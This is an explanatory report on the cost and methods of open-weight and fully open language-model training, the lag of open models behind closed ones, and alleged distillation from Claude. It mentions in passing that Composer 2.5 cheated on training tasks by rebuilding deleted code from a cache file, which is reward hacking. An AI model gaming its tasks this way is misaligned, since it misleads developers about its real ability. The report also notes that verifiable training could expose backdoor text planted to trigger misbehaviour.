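
| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million | $3.4 million |
| 32 billion | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 million | $6.8 million |
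| Other four | 0.9–6.9 billion | 5–21.9 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | $3.3 million |
| All six | | | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 million | $13.5 million |

The estimates leave out post-training, synthetic data, experiments and the training steps discarded in rollbacks. Rollbacks would have added at most 36 per cent to the largest model's compute, even if each had discarded as many steps as the largest one in its phase.

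The 32-billion-parameter model needed twice as much compute as the largest model in the family because it is dense and was trained on more text. The family also includes a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters, 4.7 billion of them active, which the team trained on the same text as the dense model. It scored within a few points of the dense model on every test, and its pre-training would have cost about $1 million, compared with $6.8 million for the dense model. A new form of attention, which the dense model lacks, may account for part of its success. Still, developers can rarely compare dense and sparse models of this size trained on identical text.

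### OLMo, Apertus and OPEN-1B

Several other organisations publish their training data and methods along with the weights, for different reasons:

| Project | Who pays | Largest model | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | 375 billion parameters | national capability and open research |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Ai2, a US non-profit, with public and private grants | 32 billion | scientific study of language models |
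| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing centre | 70 billion | a public, multilingual model |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | Gensyn, a company | 1.6 billion | training that outsiders can check exactly |

Public funding for AI often has a national aim. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, describes the United Arab Emirates as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". Mozilla describes Apertus as a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for Ai2's work on open models.

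MBZUAI calls K2-Horizon the largest fully open models in history, but that claim depends on measuring size by parameter count. The largest Apertus model is dense and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as the largest K2-Horizon model.

Gensyn's project addresses a weakness that all the others share, which is that nobody can prove the published data and code produced the published weights. Repeating the training on different chips gives slightly different results, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down to 100 both times. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds the resulting 0.8 to 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

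*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fixes the order of every sum, which makes it somewhat slower. It also fixes the order of the training text, however many chips are used. Anyone can then repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. One ordinary computer could not repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. These checks could expose text that a developer had secretly added, for instance to make the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input.

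OPEN-1B is also evidence that outsiders build on fully open models. To train it, Donaghy and colleagues adapted the recipe for Ai2's OLMo 2 to work with 8-bit numbers. The K2-Horizon team used Ai2's program for finding test questions in training text.

### Can anyone follow the recipe?

None of the six K2-Horizon models is a frontier model, although the team calls the release "a complete, transparent recipe for reproducing frontier models at various sizes". To repeat the largest model's pre-training in 90 days, a developer would need about 800 H200s and 1.1 megawatts of power. The developer would also have to collect the missing datasets and run other developers' models to produce the text for the later stages.

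The developer would also need people who can tell when to depart from the recipe. The logs show how far the engineers rewound training after each spike, but a new run on a different cluster will have different spikes. This judgment is easier to learn with 58 runs to study, but people still have to decide what to do in each new case.

The release is most useful to an organisation that has chips but little experience, such as a university with time on a national supercomputer. Such an organisation can skip much of the search for training text and settings, which may be worth more than the final run. If pre-training all six models took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole project used $60 million to $140 million of compute.

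A smaller group can use the checkpoints to repeat only part of the training. After pre-training, each of the larger models had a middle stage of training on nearly 2 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and longer documents. Researchers who want to test different text for this stage can start from the 7-billion-parameter model's last pre-training checkpoint. The test would cost about $130,000, compared with $1.5 million to pre-train the model first. With only the finished weights, they could not separate the effect of their text from everything the model had learned after pre-training.

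K2-Horizon's largest model used about a ninth of the compute in the middle estimate for Kimi K3, so its lower score is unsurprising and does not show that openness makes models worse. Money is a likelier reason why nobody has yet made a fully open frontier model. A company that published everything would save its competitors the cost of running the same experiments, which a university or government can count as a success.

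## Small teams: downloaded weights and pooled computers

A team that cannot pre-train a large model on its own cluster can download another developer's weights and train them further, or pool many people's chips over the internet. By 2026, small teams using downloaded weights had come close to the frontier on particular tasks. The largest model trained over the internet was about as good as one Meta had released in 2023.

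### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor sells a program for writing software with AI agents. In March 2026 it released its own model for this work, Composer 2, without saying which existing model it had built on. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

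Pre-training that base took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and Moonshot trained it on about 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used for K2. Under the assumptions in the $29 million example, this would cost just under $10 million. The research behind it would have used $40 million to $100 million of compute if final runs took the same share as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cursor could have afforded that, because it had raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, according to ABI Research. Downloading the base mainly saved Cursor time, experiments and the search for people who had led a large pre-training run.

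According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor then continued the pre-training on text that was mostly computer code, using Nvidia's B300 chips. To test whether this helped, Cursor gave a much smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. Versions that were better at predicting code after the extra pre-training received higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

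During Composer 2's own reinforcement learning, the model worked on programming tasks inside copies of Cursor's product, each on a separate virtual computer. It made several attempts at each task, and the software compared them much as DeepSeek's had for R1, but without dividing by the standard deviation:

**advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group**

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1, and the last earns 0.99 because it is correct but slightly too long. DeepSeek's formula gives the last attempt an advantage of −3.9, a far stronger penalty than the −0.6 for a wrong answer in the earlier example. Cursor's formula gives the same attempt −0.009.

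Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. If he was counting operations, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as it would take to train the whole hypothetical $29 million model. Synopticon Research, an unsigned website, estimates Cursor's part of the cost at $26 million to $35 million, assuming that reinforcement learning uses chips as efficiently as pre-training. At 20 per cent utilisation, the top of the range in Denain and Wu's main text, the same operations would cost about $50 million on H100s.

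Cursor also needed skilled staff. Its report names 54 people, about a fifth as many as OpenAI listed for GPT-4. Cursor's team wrote much of its own low-level training software and found, for example, that fast, approximate division made 4-bit training fail after about a hundred steps. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, ran the model while it generated its attempts.

| Test | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
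|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 61.3 | 36.0 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairing existing programs) | 73.7 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 61.7 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

Cursor ran these tests itself, except for Claude's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the public leaderboard. The 25-point gain on CursorBench is the least convincing, because Cursor wrote the test and trained Composer 2 in the same setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5, which would leave Composer 2 less than a point ahead. Terminal-Bench is better evidence of progress, because Composer 2 scores 11 points above even the 50.8 that Moonshot reports for K2.5. The gap to the frontier also looks widest on Terminal-Bench, because OpenAI reports 75.1 for GPT-5.4.

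Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. Cursor therefore tracked both the average score and the best of several attempts at each task. Both rose during training, which suggests that the model also learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

### INTELLECT-3 and a clean comparison

Prime Intellect, a company that publishes its training software, built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training and experiments took two months on a cluster of 512 H200s. That is at most about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The report has 22 authors.

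Z.ai had already turned the same base into a finished model, so any difference in scores comes from what each company did after pre-training:

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 81.9 | 73.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 74.4 | 73.3 |
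| HLE | 14.6 | 13.3 |

INTELLECT-3 gained six to eight points in mathematics, programming and broad knowledge but only about one point on the two tests of expert-level questions. Scores on those two tests may depend more on what a model learned in pre-training.

DeepSeek deserves part of the credit, because before the reinforcement learning Prime Intellect fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens of published examples, many containing reasoning that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 had written. One pass through these examples takes about 12,500 GPU-hours by the usual rule. Each step of reinforcement learning occupied 480 chips for 25 minutes and cost about $400, so about 63 steps used the same number of GPU-hours. The model wrote 4,096 answers in each step, and nearly three-quarters of the chips were used only to generate them.

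Long answers could easily have doubled the training time, because most chips sit idle if the whole cluster waits for the slowest answer in a batch. Prime Intellect's software started a new answer whenever one finished, and switched to the latest parameters even halfway through an answer. It discarded answers that had been generated using too many versions of the model. Scores were still rising when the team stopped, so a bigger budget would probably have produced a better model.

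Senghaas and colleagues don't say how much text Z.ai used to train the base model. If it was 14.8 trillion tokens, as for DeepSeek-V3, the pre-training would cost $1.7 million, slightly more than everything Prime Intellect spent. Prime Intellect had previously trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, from scratch over the internet. This time it started with a downloaded base model and used a single cluster with fast links.

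### What happens when the supplier changes its mind

A developer can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it cannot count on getting the next version. Moonshot has made its licence stricter since K2.5 (Willison, 2026). Moonshot described Cursor's use of K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI.

Before choosing Kimi K2.5, Cursor also tested Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, comparing the models' knowledge of programming and how well they kept track of a long series of edits. Kimi and DeepSeek models share an attention design, so some of Cursor's software would have worked with either. But all three models came from Chinese companies, so a change in Chinese government policy could affect them all at once.

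The downloaded base model also accounts for a shrinking share of the total training cost. Composer 2.5, released by May 2026, uses the same base, but Cursor trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rewrite it so that the program's tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by reconstructing part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

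Build Fast with AI cites a chart published by Cursor in which K2 accounts for 7.5 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute, K2.5's further training for 7.5 per cent, and Cursor's own training for 85 per cent. The equal shares for the two Kimi stages fit their token counts, about 15 trillion each. Cursor's own training therefore used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly double the figure for Composer 2. Repeating Moonshot's pre-training would have added a third to Cursor's compute for Composer 2, but only 18 per cent for Composer 2.5.

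As its own share grew, Cursor ran short of chips. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April, Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". The two companies began training a larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. That would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to what xAI used for Grok 4. SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion, gaining a team that had already made a good coding model. The first model they trained together, Grok 4.5, took tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

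### How distant computers train one model

A team that pools computers does not need anyone else's weights, but home and office internet connections are far too slow for chips to share their corrections after every step. So in a decentralised run, the workers (each a server or group of servers) train separately for many steps, then exchange compressed summaries of what changed.

The largest run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe each round of training:

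1. Every worker starts from the same model and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the text.
2. The worker calculates how far each parameter has moved and divides these changes into blocks of 4,096.
3. From each block it sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position.
4. It stores whatever it did not send and adds 95 per cent of that to the changes in the next round.
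5. All workers download each other's updates and apply the average, so that they have the same model again.

The fourth step keeps small but steady changes from getting lost. Suppose a parameter needs to move by 1 unit every round, but only changes above 5 are sent. The unsent change is stored, and the stored amount grows from 1 to 1.95, then 2.85, and passes 5 in the sixth round. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that rounding and leaving out numbers both make the updates less accurate, and that developers often compensate by storing what wasn't sent.

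Compression shrinks each block of 4,096 numbers, each 32 bits long, to 896 bits, a factor of 146. That reduces a full update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Workers also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, so each sends about 4,400 times less data than if it shared every correction in full.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, rewarded participants. Because the rewards gave people a reason to send junk or copy someone else's work, a checking program tested a sample of the updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors. An update should help most on the text assigned to the worker that sent it, so a worker whose update helped more on other text got a negative score. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single worker could dominate the average.

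### Covenant-72B against the frontier

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, about 17 at a time. The table compares it with Prime Intellect's earlier training run over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
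| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 with a little over half the compute, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Covenant AI could use a carefully filtered public dataset, and Llama 2 was more than two and a half years old by then, so the result does not show that training over the internet is more efficient. Covenant-72B took about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3, a thirteenth as much as Kimi K2.5's pre-training and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

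Covenant-72B is a finished model that people can download. 0G, a competitor, points out that its software handled a model with 107 billion parameters in 2025, but that was a test of the method.

Lidin and colleagues report that in each round the workers computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1. The reported download speed of at most 500 megabits per second does not fit this result. With 20 workers, each has to download 19 updates of about 2 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at that speed and leave the chips idle for about a third of the time. The numbers would fit if the speed was 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast.

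Few people could take part even with a fast connection. Each participant has to store the whole model, which takes more than a terabyte at 16 bytes per parameter, so Covenant AI expected each one to have at least eight B200 chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a successor with a trillion parameters. That model would need 16 terabytes, so every participant would need about 90 B200s with fast links between them, unless the developers found a way to split the model among participants.

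BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) suggests that internet training could catch up with centralised training within a few years, because compute for internet training is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for centralised training. At those rates, closing a thousandfold gap would take five years, but compute for internet training would have to grow 3.2 million-fold. Covenant-72B used about 135 chips at a time, so the network would need the equivalent of more than 400 million of them.

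One small team has started a larger training run on donated chips, a gift few teams can expect. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the ten staff of Marin, an open research project, began pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. They planned to use 18 trillion tokens. With 23 billion active parameters, the run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute of Covenant-72B, and would cost $4 million at the usual rent. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

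Scattered computers may be more useful for reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating answers. The sites generating answers need the latest parameters but don't have to exchange anything with each other. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning spread across the world, and Cursor generated Composer 2's answers on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor sent those clusters only the changes to the model, compressed to a few gigabytes. Each site still has to hold the whole model, but one server with eight H200s is enough for K2.5, whose files take up 595 gigabytes. The machines that adjust the parameters have to stay close together, but in INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning they made up only 16 of the 60 servers.

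## How far open models trail, and how much they owe to copying

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, depending on who measures the lag and which tests they use. Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

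### Measuring a lag

*How far behind are open models?* applies this method to 17 tests. On most of them, the thresholds are 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. A threshold does not count until an open-weight model crosses it, however long ago a closed model did.

A lag of six months means that today's best open-weight model is as good as the best closed model of six months ago. How long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model is a separate question. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls it a forecasting exercise that depends on assumptions about compute and talent, among other things.

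Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open-weight model's main score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

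Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was five months behind at release. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5 per cent of the samples, the lag falls to 4.3 months or less, because the next model to take the lead, GPT-5.2, came out on 11 December. Either lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

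In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months. That average covered almost three years and the later average only five months, so the two figures are weak evidence that the lag is growing.

Two government bodies run their own tests: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) estimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's capability with a method from school testing, which rates students and exam questions on the same scale:

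**chance of solving a task = σ(model's capability − task's difficulty)**

The function σ turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a probability of success, which is 50 per cent when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

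AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table adds results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which lists its studies.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
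|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | many, combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | best available, January to May 2026 | many, combined | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | best available, 2026 | public | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | best available, 2026 | private | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | five fields | 8 months |
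| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several fields | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The choice of tests makes the largest difference. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with models that were only two months older, according to CAISI. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

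| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | yes | 97 | 92 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | yes | 90 | 91 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity puzzles) | yes | 32 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 44 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly not | 46 | 63 |

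V4-Pro kept up on well-known public tests but fell behind on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers tune their models to the tests customers look at. But V4-Pro also did badly on the public cybersecurity test, so its weakness depends on the skill being tested as well as whether the questions are private.

Private tests can overstate the lag. OpenAI funded one of the private mathematics tests and has access to most of its problems. Also, to keep their questions secret, some testers use outside hosting companies, which may run an open-weight model with small errors. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4-Pro on cloud servers it set up itself, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain its figure of eight months.

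The lag also varies within a single field. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind in cybersecurity. It reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5. In May, ten weeks before K3's release, Dario Amodei had said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead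 can shrink, but K3's general scores do not contradict Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber skills.

All these measurements begin at a closed model's release, or later. Developers often finish a model well before then; DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year. If a company releases a model three months after finishing it, an open-weight model that trails the release by four months trails the completion by seven.

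Open models' lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes cycles in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, then others work out what it did and close the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest lag around January 2025, when DeepSeek had just copied the idea of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven months.

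### How long a small team has to wait

A small team that cannot train a frontier model can wait until someone releases an open-weight model with the skill it needs. If past lags continue, the wait after a closed model first shows the skill would be roughly:

- four to six months for questions like those in public tests of mathematics and science
- four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks
- eight to ten months for unfamiliar problems, such as those in private tests

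AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. Open models may also take longer to catch up on everyday work than any test suggests. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that closed developers learn more from business customers and train their models less for tests.

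The team then needs hardware to run the model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year, so a team with one such card waits longer than a team that can rent a server. Open-weight models can be cheap to use. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices, though other hosts may charge different prices.

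Many users don't need to wait for open models to catch up, because older capabilities are enough. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. Older capabilities can also be enough for harmful uses. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier at the time.

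### Three explanations for a short lag

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier. Epoch AI considers three explanations: their own research, methods copied from the leaders, and distillation. Each can narrow the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. A new method that halves everyone's costs, for example, leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

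Followers have invented important methods, including DeepSeek's latent attention. A failed full-scale experiment also costs them less, so they can take more risks. But the leaders can test more ideas and pay staff more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore doubts that followers discover methods faster than leaders do.

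Published methods spread quickly. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a form of attention with a fixed-size memory. By mid-2026, Moonshot had built on the idea for Kimi K3, and Alibaba had adopted a related design. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, and they can also study Moonshot's and Alibaba's open-weight models.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that training a new model takes about three months, even for a follower that learns all of a leader's methods on the day of release. An average lag of four months therefore leaves only one month to work out what the leader did. Followers must often be working on similar ideas already, unless they can catch up by changing only the post-training, which is faster.

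Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. It guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

### What distillation can transfer

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two meanings of distillation. In the technical sense, a smaller "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to the next word. If the teacher gives "mat" 70 per cent, "sofa" 20 per cent and "floor" 10 per cent after "the cat sat on the", the student learns all three numbers. In the everyday sense, the student trains on text the teacher has written, so it might see only "mat". An AI company's customers can normally do only the second kind, because they do not get the full probabilities.

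DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much the student's size matters. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's answers:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

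The 7-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but scored nearly a third lower than R1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The smallest student did little better on GPQA than the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. A small model can learn how to work through a problem from a large model's answers more easily than it can learn everything the large model knows.

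Other evidence on how much distillation saves is indirect. Ai2's OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

Distillation cannot provide skills that the teacher's owner withholds from customers. It also does not give the student's developer the software, practice tasks or experience needed to improve the model further.

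### Anthropic's allegations

Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

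In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The alleged campaign would have averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

The last column below assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. This assumption comes from *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic published on Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, who used to work on Ai2's OLMo models.

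| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted | Tokens, if Lambert's assumption holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | using tools, coding, images | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, using tools | 130–330 billion |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | over 28.8 million | not specified | 290–720 billion |

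Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax valued the newest model's answers.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Anthropic's February announcement includes no reply from the other three companies. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. Outsiders cannot check these accounts because the evidence is in the accusers' records. The accusers also compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

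Anthropic says it has improved detection, tightened checks on some kinds of account, and shared information with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after that announcement, so the early measures did not stop large-scale collection.

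### Lambert's counter-argument

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Lambert agrees that the data MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers may follow steps that the model being trained would never take, so developers can't use them to tell which of its own tendencies to strengthen.

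Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes the same argument and adds that distillation can still help reinforcement learning get started. Reinforcement learning cannot start if the model never succeeds, and it is very slow if success is rare. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts at a problem give it only a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success. If a teacher's examples raise the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81 per cent, and the model can then improve by itself. Beren concludes that losing access to Western models would not particularly harm Chinese developers' reinforcement learning.

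But the example also shows why a small amount of distillation could matter a lot. Without it, the developer would need another way to get the first successes, perhaps by paying experts to write solutions. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert accepts that distillation is probably most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and open-weight models now write good enough examples to replace Claude or GPT for some of this work.

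Lambert's main example is Kimi K3. He argues that distillation played at most a relatively small part in it, because Moonshot solved many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to have used it to train K3. But the timing rules out only that model, and Moonshot could have used older versions of Claude. K3's strong results also don't show how Moonshot achieved them.

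K2-Horizon is evidence that distillation can still matter after reinforcement learning. At that stage, the team fine-tuned the largest model on examples from other developers' models, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 46 to 70. A team with more compute for reinforcement learning might have gained less from these examples.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Nobody has yet measured well how much of open models' catching up is due to distillation. Counts of exchanges show how much text a developer may have collected, but not how much of it the developer used or how much its model improved as a result.

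The best test of how much a model owes to copying would be to train it twice, once with the closed model's answers and once with an equal amount of other text. Only a developer that has those answers could run this test, and the accused companies have little reason to publish the result. Fully open projects could run a similar test with open-weight teachers, but they would have to account for the chance that those teachers were themselves trained on output from Claude or GPT.

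Differences between skills are weaker evidence. If distillation explains most of the catching up, followers should be closest in skills that closed models freely demonstrate, such as coding, and furthest behind in skills that closed models refuse to demonstrate. K3's weak cybersecurity results fit this pattern, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity.

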